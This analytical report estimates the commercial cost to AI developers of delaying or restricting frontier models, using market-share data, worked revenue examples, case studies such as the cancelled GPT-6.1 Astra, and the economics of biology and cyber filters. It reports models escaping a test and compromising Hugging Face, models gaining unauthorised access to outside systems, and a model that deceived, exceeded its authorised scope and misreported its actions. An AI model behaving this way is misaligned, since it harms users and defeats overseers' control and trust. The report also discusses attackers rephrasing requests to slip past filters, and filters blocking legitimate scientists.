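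Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, publishes a monthly index of its customers' AI purchases. The index covers more than 85,000 US businesses, according to Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, and a business counts as an adopter if it pays for any AI product during the month. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in May 2026, when 41% of businesses paid for Anthropic's products and 39% paid for OpenAI's, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, on a Ukrainian news site. By October, Anthropic had reached 44.8% and OpenAI 40.6%, according to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, had only 6.3% but had gained 2.2 points in a month.

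Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares both changed by less than four points in five months, despite the many new models. One reason is that many businesses buy from both. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for any AI, but the two companies' shares added up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of customers, or half of those buying AI, must have paid both. A business like that can shift nearly all its spending from one to the other without changing the index.

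Customer counts also don't show how concentrated revenue is. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, finds that 1% of businesses, or about 850 in a sample of 85,000, provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. Most of these are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. Their median spending is $10,200 per employee per month, against $16.32 at the median firm. The cost of a delay therefore depends heavily on these customers, many of whom have engineers who can swap one model for another. *The AI Colander* describes startups that switch each month to whichever model is best. That is an investor's generalisation, but if the biggest spenders behave this way, a delayed developer would lose them quickly and could win them back just as quickly.

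Ramp's sample leans towards technology companies and leaves out large firms that manage their spending through other providers. The index also serves as advertising for Ramp, which sells tools for controlling this kind of spending. Surveys of business buyers draw on a wider population but often don't cover whether buyers would change supplier. Benaich, an investor in AI companies, cites a survey by McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI. Nearly nine in ten of the 1,719 respondents, from 97 countries, said their organisations regularly used AI. That figure doesn't show how many would change supplier if a new model came out late.

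### What lost customers could cost

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Suppose a delay moves 2% of this, or $340 million a quarter, to rivals. The 2% is an assumption, so the calculations that follow don't estimate what any actual delay has cost.

If Anthropic's loss halves each quarter, it loses $340 million, then $170 million, then $85 million, and so on, for a total of about $0.7 billion. If the loss stays at $340 million a quarter for two years, the total is about $2.7 billion.

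| Share of the remaining loss that returns each quarter | Total lost over two years |
|---|---|
| All of it | $0.34 billion |
| Half | $0.68 billion |
| A quarter | $1.22 billion |
| A tenth | $1.94 billion |
| None | $2.72 billion |

If Anthropic waits twice as long, loses 4% at the start instead of 2%, and recovers half the remaining loss each quarter, the delay costs about $1.4 billion in total. That is half what the shorter delay costs if no customers return. The total therefore depends more on how long customers stay away than on how long the delay lasts. But a longer delay may also keep customers away longer, because it gives them more time to rebuild their systems around a rival's model.

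The example also assumes constant revenue, which understates a lasting loss for a growing company. With growth of 10% a quarter, a permanent loss of 2% would cost about $3.9 billion over two years. If the company recovered half the loss each quarter, growth would barely change the total, raising it to about $0.8 billion.

A shortage of computing capacity would make a delay less costly. *The Epoch Brief* reports research by Epoch AI suggesting that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. A developer that already sells all its computing capacity can serve other customers when some leave, so it might lose 2% of its users but almost none of its revenue.

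No dataset yet separates the effect of a safety delay from the effects of price, quality and computing capacity, so no measured figure can replace the 2%. A loss of that size would be hard to detect anyway, because the market can shift by more than that in a month. The number of Ramp customers paying Anthropic rose by about 2.5% in October, and the average price per million tokens fell by 21% over a month.

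The summer of 2026 shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a delay from other causes of lost business. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, noted that analysts had to rely on spending data like Ramp's because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic then published its finances. Kharazian credited OpenAI's recovery to a strong new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and to disappointing demand for Claude Fable 5, which he attributed to its price and data-retention requirements. If Anthropic had also delayed a model that summer, analysts could not have told from Ramp's figures how much of its lost business was due to the delay.

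Developers are more willing to hold a model back when they are comfortably ahead or have too little computing power to serve more customers. They lose less by waiting in either case, so the delays they choose are likely to cost less than one they have to make because of a bad test result during a close race.

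## What happened when developers held models back?

Anthropic and OpenAI have held back a model or its training at least five times since 2022. Only two of those decisions followed a finding that a model might be dangerously capable, and in both cases the capability was real, so none of the five was a delay over a false alarm about capabilities.

| Model | What raised the alarm | What the developer held back | For how long |
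|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude (Anthropic, 2022) | Fear of starting a race, not a test result | Public release | About six months |
| Mythos-class models (Anthropic, 2026) | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | General release | About four months |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Possible "Critical" cyber ability | Some training, and the release | 27 days from alarm to release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Deception and exceeding its authorised scope | The whole model | Permanently, though a successor came in November |
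| Next Claude generation (Anthropic, 2026) | No incident; a higher standard for training | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks |

### The first Claude

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, but held it back for roughly six months. No test had found a dangerous ability, but the company wanted to use the model for safety research and feared that a public launch would set off a commercial race.

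OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Claude came out in March 2023, on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic said it was now willing to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the models already on the market had narrowed.

The race began anyway, so the delay put it off by a few months at most. By waiting, Anthropic may have missed its chance at the position OpenAI then took among ordinary users, for whom "ChatGPT" became almost another word for chatbot. But an earlier Claude would not necessarily have been as successful, because Anthropic was a much smaller company with no consumer product, and ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI. Anthropic also recovered in at least one market, later overtaking OpenAI among Ramp's business customers.

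### The Mythos-class models

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, and their skill at breaking into software worried the company. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so an attacker with the same model might have found and used many of them too.

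Constantin reports that until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models. The group included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so Anthropic kept Mythos from the public but not from every competitor. The general release in June came with stronger cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and restricted access to Mythos because of its cyber and biological abilities. The four-month delay therefore ended only for the version with the stronger safeguards.

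While Anthropic held back its strongest model, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot all released leading models in April, and Google had already released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May, which News Times' *Anthropic unveils new flagship AI model that’s better at coding* (2026) describes as a bid to stay ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's customers therefore kept getting better models throughout the delay, which probably limited how many of them left. But the stronger Claude was available only to the partners, and Opus 4.7 scored slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index.

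OpenAI came close to matching Mythos before Anthropic made it generally available. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, which went on sale in late April, and found it about as good as Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. That was two to three months after Anthropic first had its models. OpenAI judged that this generation had not reached its highest danger level, a rating it first gave to GPT-6 Astra.

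The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 took longer to come close to Mythos. In October, eight months after Mythos first existed and four months after the general release, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3 nearly matched it at cyber exploits.

These dates give a rough idea of what the delay could achieve. An attacker able to get past OpenAI's safeguards had a comparable tool by late April, so Anthropic's delay did less to hinder that attacker from then on. An attacker who needed a model that no company could monitor or switch off had to wait for something like GLM-5.3. Against that attacker, defenders may have had up to eight months to find and repair flaws, and would have had less if Anthropic had released Mythos in February with weak safeguards.

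Amodei said "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending his company against Nathan Calvin's criticism, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice, and he gave no figure for lost users or revenue. Still, the dates support his claim about the lead. If OpenAI needed only a few months to catch up on cyber tasks, four months without a general release used up most or all of that lead.

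Losing the lead did not obviously drive customers away from Anthropic. It overtook OpenAI on Ramp's index in May, while its best model, Mythos, was still off the market. It might have gained even more customers with Mythos on sale, but it would have needed enough computing power to serve them.

Anthropic spent the time between April and June building safeguards and still kept Mythos 5 restricted, so the June release alone can't show that the company had exaggerated the danger in April, though some critics took it as proof. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for research at Anthropic, said at the launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

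The security company AISLE gave the critics a better argument when it found that small open models, given the relevant pieces of code, could also recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. Mythos may therefore have been less unusual than Anthropic implied in its announcement. But locating the right piece of code is much of the work of finding a flaw, and recognising a flaw is easier than writing an attack that exploits it.

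The flaws were real, so Anthropic was right about the model's ability. It is harder to know how much damage attackers would have done with the model. In June Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", which describes its effect on governments and security teams better than its effect on crime. GLM-5.3 should provide more evidence, since anyone can run it without a company's filters. If serious attacks rise little in the months after its release, the critics will have a stronger case than they had in June.

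### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. Critical is the top cyber threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

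OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it delayed the release until it had tested its safeguards. Some training had already stopped because of an incident in July, when other OpenAI models escaped from a test and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI responded to that incident by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted it ten days later.

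By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that the alarm was correct, and *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how it checked. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the answers might have leaked into its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had yet reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

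OpenAI took 25 days to settle whether Astra had the cyber ability. The equivalent question about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons is still open after more than a year, because no test of it has been as direct as a working exploit. A developer should therefore be able to recognize a false alarm and end the delay far sooner when the alarm concerns cyber abilities than when it concerns biological ones.

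OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the alarm. Customers in the company's Daybreak security programme got the model first. OpenAI would have spent some of those 27 days on testing anyway, and it had announced no release date from which to measure a delay. Rumours had suggested a launch earlier in the summer, and the pause after the Hugging Face incident may explain part of the gap between the rumoured launch and the actual one.

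Anthropic at first took the opposite position from OpenAI. In mid-August, it published a 186-page risk report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was also using an unreleased system, "Model 2", heavily inside the company, and the system was a noticeable improvement on many tasks. Anthropic could therefore gain from OpenAI's pause even without releasing its strongest model.

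On the day OpenAI confirmed the Astra alarm, Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the update addressed complaints about price, data sharing and refusals. Meanwhile, OpenAI was warning its customers that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

Anthropic's advantage was smaller than this contrast suggests, because it also stopped some training after its own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Fortune reports that some people in the industry credited the pauses at both companies to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for slower development. If both leading companies are delayed by a week, neither loses ground to the other, but both may lose ground to Google or Chinese developers.

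OpenAI said that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That expense continues after the release, so it comes more from the safeguards than from the delay. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI's pace of releases had fallen behind its rivals', but this is an analyst's impression rather than a measure of lost sales.

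The pause may also have helped OpenAI keep researchers. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without the pause. A developer that counts only the customers it might lose by waiting would overlook this benefit.

After its four-week delay, OpenAI said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). This is OpenAI's description of its own product, but it does not suggest that the company fell behind during the delay. Reuters reported later in September that Anthropic was considering a faster release in response, so a delayed launch can still put pressure on competitors.

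### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked it to do without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done.

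OpenAI's concern about GPT-6.1 was its behaviour. The company already sold a model with Critical cyber ability, and it did not say that GPT-6.1 had crossed a new capability threshold. The problem came partly from the model's persistence, which customers wanted. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

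How much business a company loses by withholding a model depends partly on the danger the model poses. A model that can break into computers may still be an excellent product for honest customers, so the company gives up good business by withholding it. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared such an agent to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. If OpenAI had released the model and it had damaged customers' files or accounts, the company might have lost more business than it did by cancelling.

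Baronchelli also pointed out that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely the model was to cause harm, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bad test results would have carried over to ordinary use. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process. OpenAI had something to gain from looking careful, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

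Customers still had recent models to use. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra that month, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so people who wanted the October upgrade waited less than two months for a replacement. Anthropic went ahead with its own launch on the day the cancellation became public, which gave anyone choosing between the two companies that week a new reason to try Claude.

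OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. This is very weak evidence of what the decision cost, although the timing makes the model's cancellation an obvious possible cause.

Measuring that cost requires knowing what OpenAI would have earned in October and November with GPT-6.1 on sale. The cancellation was expensive if revenue would otherwise have grown by 5%, but it may have kept revenue from falling if the model's behaviour would have driven customers away. Flat revenue is consistent with either. Anthropic's competing launch, price cuts and the damage to OpenAI's reputation from the Hugging Face incident could all have held growth down as well. GPT-6.1 wasn't due until October, so its absence can't explain any earlier slowdown.

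### Anthropic's November 2026 delay

Reports of Anthropic's announcement on 30 November differ on what the company delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says Anthropic delayed a model's release by six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, says it delayed pretraining. Amodei's essay supports Lotz's account. Anthropic may extend the delay if its safety work isn't ready by January.

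The confusion is understandable because the essay also describes two other delays. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which pushed back some launches. It had also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei did not say how long either lasted, so there is no published length for the delay that directly postponed sales, only for the one furthest from any customer.

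When Anthropic limits internal use of a model, it loses some of the research help that it keeps when it only pauses a release. The pretraining delay has no immediate effect on sales, and Rojas notes that it did not change the availability of current Claude models. Any commercial effect will come later in 2027, when the next generation reaches the market later than it would have without the delay.

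None of these cases followed an alarming capability evaluation of a particular model. In one, Anthropic had not begun to train the model, so it could not have tested it. The classifier pause is closer, but the problem Anthropic reported was that its safeguards were not yet good enough for more capable models.

Anthropic may have lost less than the full six weeks of progress. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post about the announcement, one reader asks whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would now spend its computing power on the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Both could be right, since Anthropic may have sincerely postponed the run and still put the idle computers to good use.

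Anthropic's rivals kept improving their models. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra that month. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind attributed the latest improvement in its Gemini models to AI's help in building its own successors. Anthropic, by contrast, will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models, which adds a small delay to every future generation.

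Investors did not seem alarmed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This does not show that the delay was harmless or helped the company, because investors had other news to consider that morning. Amodei's essay also covered large staff transfers and his proposals for legislation, and over the weekend there had been rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption with AI. The company had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts doubted them.

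Investors may also have taken the voluntary delay as a sign that Anthropic was comfortably ahead, less likely to suffer a disastrous security breach, or better placed if the government tightened the rules for everyone. Any of these beliefs could raise the price even if investors also expected the delay to lose Anthropic some customers.

To isolate the effect of an announcement, economists usually estimate how a share's price would have moved without it, based on the share's past relationship with the wider market. Anthropic's shares had been trading only since 19 November, so there was almost no price history to use. An opening price is also a poor basis for the comparison because early moves can reverse within hours.

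The loss would probably also be too small to detect. If Anthropic was worth $1 trillion, to use a round figure, a 7% rise would be worth $70 billion. In the earlier example, a delay that permanently moved 2% of Anthropic's revenue to its rivals cost the company about $2.7 billion over two years. Even if all of that had been profit, it would have lowered the company's value by less than 0.3%, which nobody could distinguish within a 7% movement.

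## What does it cost to restrict a model instead of delaying it?

A developer worried about one dangerous ability can block it and release the rest of the model, so most customers don't have to wait. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos-class model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". The company instead launched the model with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, and refined the filter while customers used the model for other work.

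A developer that delays a model loses business until the release, whereas a filter blocks some legitimate requests for as long as it runs. If the concern about the model was mistaken, the developer keeps losing that business with no safety benefit.

### From a threshold to a filter

Once a developer decides that a model has, or may have, crossed a threshold, it has to turn that judgement into rules about particular requests. Anthropic writes a "constitution" for its filter, with rules about what to block and what to allow. It then uses the rules to generate examples for training a classifier that screens requests and answers. When the classifier detects blocked biology material, the request goes from Fable 5 to a "fallback" model, Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

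Rules are hardest to write for dual-use work, which can help or harm people depending on who does it. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic blocks dual-use requests as well as clearly harmful ones, and it also blocks some that are very likely harmless as a safety margin. The filters Anthropic put on Claude Opus 4 a year earlier were much narrower.

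A filter can turn away a legitimate scientist even when it works as intended. Better training reduces how many requests the filter misclassifies, but it doesn't help a virologist whose work the filter is meant to block. Material the user didn't type can also trigger the filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results.

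### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose a developer receives one million biology requests, of which ten are malicious. Its filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. That amounts to nine or ten malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Only about one blocked request in a thousand is malicious, because nearly all the requests are legitimate to begin with.

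| Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | Number per million | Number for each malicious request stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | about 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 105 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 11 |
| 0.001% | 10 | about 1 |

Blocking many legitimate requests to stop one malicious one can be worthwhile if the harm is large enough. Suppose each wrongful block costs $10 in lost work and business, and one malicious request in a million, if answered, causes a $100 billion disaster. Stopping a malicious request then prevents $100,000 of expected harm, while the roughly 1,050 wrongful blocks that come with it cost about $10,500.

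Tightening the same filter could still be a mistake. If the tighter filter catches 99% of malicious requests instead of 95%, but wrongly blocks 3% of legitimate requests instead of 1%, it stops 0.4 more malicious requests and 20,000 more legitimate ones. That costs $200,000 and prevents $40,000 of expected harm. If a disaster were ten times as likely, the tighter filter would be worth the cost. These prices and probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real probability of disaster to within a factor of ten, so two careful developers could reasonably choose very different filters.

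Attackers can also rephrase a request and try again. If a filter missed 5% of attempts at random, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting through at least once in 14 tries. Developers therefore want filters that miss far less than 5%, which tends to mean blocking more legitimate requests. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology filter refuses before the model has answered. A scientist whom the filter blocks by mistake pays for both the refused request and the answer from Opus.

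### Refusals and computing costs

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues tested an early version on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from the company's chat service (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later versions of the classifiers, which target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers tested each version by paying people to attack it and counting the serious weaknesses those people found. A weakness was serious if one method of attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

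| Version | Share of all traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 0.073% | 100 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads the answer alongside the request | 0.038% | 150 | 8.9 |
| A cheap filter, then a better one for suspicious exchanges | 0.036% | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| A probe inside the model, then a separate filter | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5.1 |

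The latest version saves most of its computing through the probe, a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity that takes almost no computing to run. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the filter that needs more computing. If the system in the first row needed about as much computing as the one from January 2025, the latest version would add less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model. The extra computing is therefore no longer much of a reason to prefer a delay to a filter of this kind.

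The refusal rates are low partly because they are shares of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology. If one request in fifty concerned biology and all the refusals fell on those requests, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 2.5% of biology requests were refused. The rate would be higher still for people in the most sensitive fields. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filters did.

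These rates also don't apply to Fable 5 at launch, because Anthropic had set its filter to block nearly the whole subject. How much the rules block can matter far more to biologists than how accurately the classifier applies them.

### Anthropic's biology filters

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the model's safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would frustrate some users. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers objected as soon as they learned that the company would redirect questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the excessive blocking became a running joke.

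Amodei acknowledged the problem in his 21 October reply to Nathan Calvin's criticism. He said that a filter with very few misses will have many false positives, according to the text Mowshowitz reproduces. Constantin reports him saying that biologists joke about the safeguards and that competitors sometimes use the safeguards as a selling point against Anthropic. Amodei also said that the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

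Amodei had reason to stress the sacrifice, as with the Mythos delay, but his account is plausible because a rival's salesperson can easily show a drug company a question that Claude won't answer. His account doesn't show how many customers left. A drug company might buy a rival's model for its laboratories and keep Claude for its programmers, so Anthropic would lose some revenue but not the customer.

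By early August, Anthropic had rewritten the filter's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The change mostly helped doctors and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

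The same announcement called biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. Three weeks later, Anthropic offered 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions for a year (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). A biologist who accepted could use Fable 5 to write code but would still get Opus for much of their research.

Filters can affect other work too. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives scores for Fable 5.1 and for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and Opus 5 scored 52.3%. Fable 5.1, the public version, therefore kept less than half of Mythos 5.1's lead over Opus 5. Some of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 may be chance, and customers whose work looks less like hacking than the test does would lose less. Anthropic also loosened the cyber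 filter with this release, letting Fable 5.1 look for software flaws but not write attacks that exploit them. It expected its cyber safeguards to interrupt programmers about 60% less often per session.

### Access for people the developer has checked

A filter usually has little information about who sent a request. In a verified-access programme, the developer checks who the users are before giving them a model with looser filters. Suppose vetted scientists send 100,000 of the million requests in the earlier example. None of their requests are malicious, but they account for half of the wrongful blocks because the scientists ask the most sensitive questions. Exempting the scientists would spare 5,000 legitimate requests without letting through any more malicious ones. But if one of the scientists were an attacker, or if an attacker stole an account, the remaining protection would be weaker.

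Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Participants can use Mythos 5.1 for professional research, with its other safeguards still in place. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, the programme had enrolled only its first participants, and only US organisations could get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had avoided a general delay but had in effect imposed one on most biologists, who had been waiting since June for research use of a Mythos-class model while programmers used one all summer. By November, researchers could apply for advanced capabilities through the programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

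Security teams can apply for access in a similar way. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, all of which include the company's most capable models. Anthropic still says its public models block most cyber work, so security firms have good reason to apply.

OpenAI has comparable arrangements for biology. Its *Trusted access for biology research* lets vetted organisations use the company's main models for legitimate life-science work, and directs those that need its strongest biological abilities to a separate model, GPT-Rosalind. Applicants have to describe their organisation and what they plan to do. The *Life science research special access program* covers selected institutions with OpenAI service agreements. After considering their biosafety and security controls, OpenAI allows them more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still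 blocks help with weapons. For cybersecurity, OpenAI has the Daybreak programme, whose customers got GPT-6 Astra first.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use filters and vet users, so a biologist who leaves Anthropic may find similar obstacles at OpenAI. OpenAI can win that biologist over only if its filters are looser or its approval is quicker. A large drug company can probably satisfy either developer's checks. A start-up with three employees, or a university laboratory outside the United States, may find it harder and have more reason to choose whichever model it can use immediately.

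### When is a filter cheaper than a delay?

Suppose a delay would keep a new model for *D* months from all customers, while a filter would keep it for *F* months from those who provide a share *s* of revenue. If customers without access leave at the same rate in both cases, the filter costs less when *s* × *F* is less than *D*.

| Share of revenue affected by the filter | Time before the filter costs as much as a two-month delay |
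|---|---|
| 2% | 100 months |
| 10% | 20 months |
| 40% | 5 months |

On this simple comparison, a narrow biology filter is nearly always cheaper than a delay for a company that sells mainly to programmers. A broad cyber filter is riskier, because many of the biggest spenders among Ramp's customers are technology companies, whose ordinary coding can look like hacking. The fallback reduces the loss, since blocked customers still get an answer. But those customers are effectively getting Opus from Anthropic, and they will compare it with the best model a rival lets them use.

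How long a restriction lasts also depends on the kind of alarm that prompted it. Developers can check cyber alarms much faster than biological ones, so they could remove a mistaken cyber filter fairly soon, while a mistaken biology filter may stay in place for the model's whole commercial life. But a restricted release, unlike withholding the model from everyone, brings in reports of wrongly blocked requests, which Anthropic says help it narrow the filters.

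A developer has little choice but to delay a model when filters can't address the danger. Filters could not have fixed GPT-6.1 Astra's deception, and they give no protection if someone steals the weights. A developer also needs to delay if attackers can reliably get past its filter.

Restricting a model helps least when a rival offers the same dangerous ability with weaker filters. The ten malicious users can go to the rival, and so can some of the scientists who made the 10,000 wrongly blocked requests.

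## When do safety frameworks let a developer do less because of a rival?

OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules for when a rival is less careful than they are. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it meets certain conditions. Anthropic promises to delay a model only in some competitive situations and decides case by case in the rest. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have published looser language, some of which lets a rival's release change whether a model counts as dangerous.

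### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for a model's biological and chemical abilities, its cyber abilities, and its ability to speed up AI research. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical model creates a new kind of risk. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical.

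The competitor clause applies when another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires, but only if it does all of the following:

- rigorously confirms that the other company has done this
- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment
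- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to back up that claim.

The adjustment has to be in the same area, so a rival's weak biology filter would not allow OpenAI to loosen its cyber safeguards. The thresholds and tests do not change. OpenAI says only that it "could" adjust, so it remains free to keep waiting.

OpenAI's summary of the clause, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), is slightly narrower than the framework itself. In the summary, the clause applies when a rival releases a high-risk system, while the framework also covers a rival that develops one. This difference may matter little in practice, because OpenAI can test a released model by opening an account but could rarely confirm what a competitor is running internally.

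OpenAI needs far stronger evidence to use the clause than to pause its own model. In August 2026 it paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. To invoke the clause, it would have to confirm that a rival's model had reached High or Critical. Suppose OpenAI delays a model because of an ambiguous biology test, and a rival then releases a model with similar scores. If OpenAI can't tell whether its own model has crossed the threshold, it can hardly confirm that the rival's has. The clause therefore helps least when results are ambiguous, which is when a false alarm is most likely. OpenAI could argue that it should treat the rival's model as High for the same precautionary reason, but the wording leaves unclear whether that would count.

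OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. No outside body has to agree that the conditions hold.

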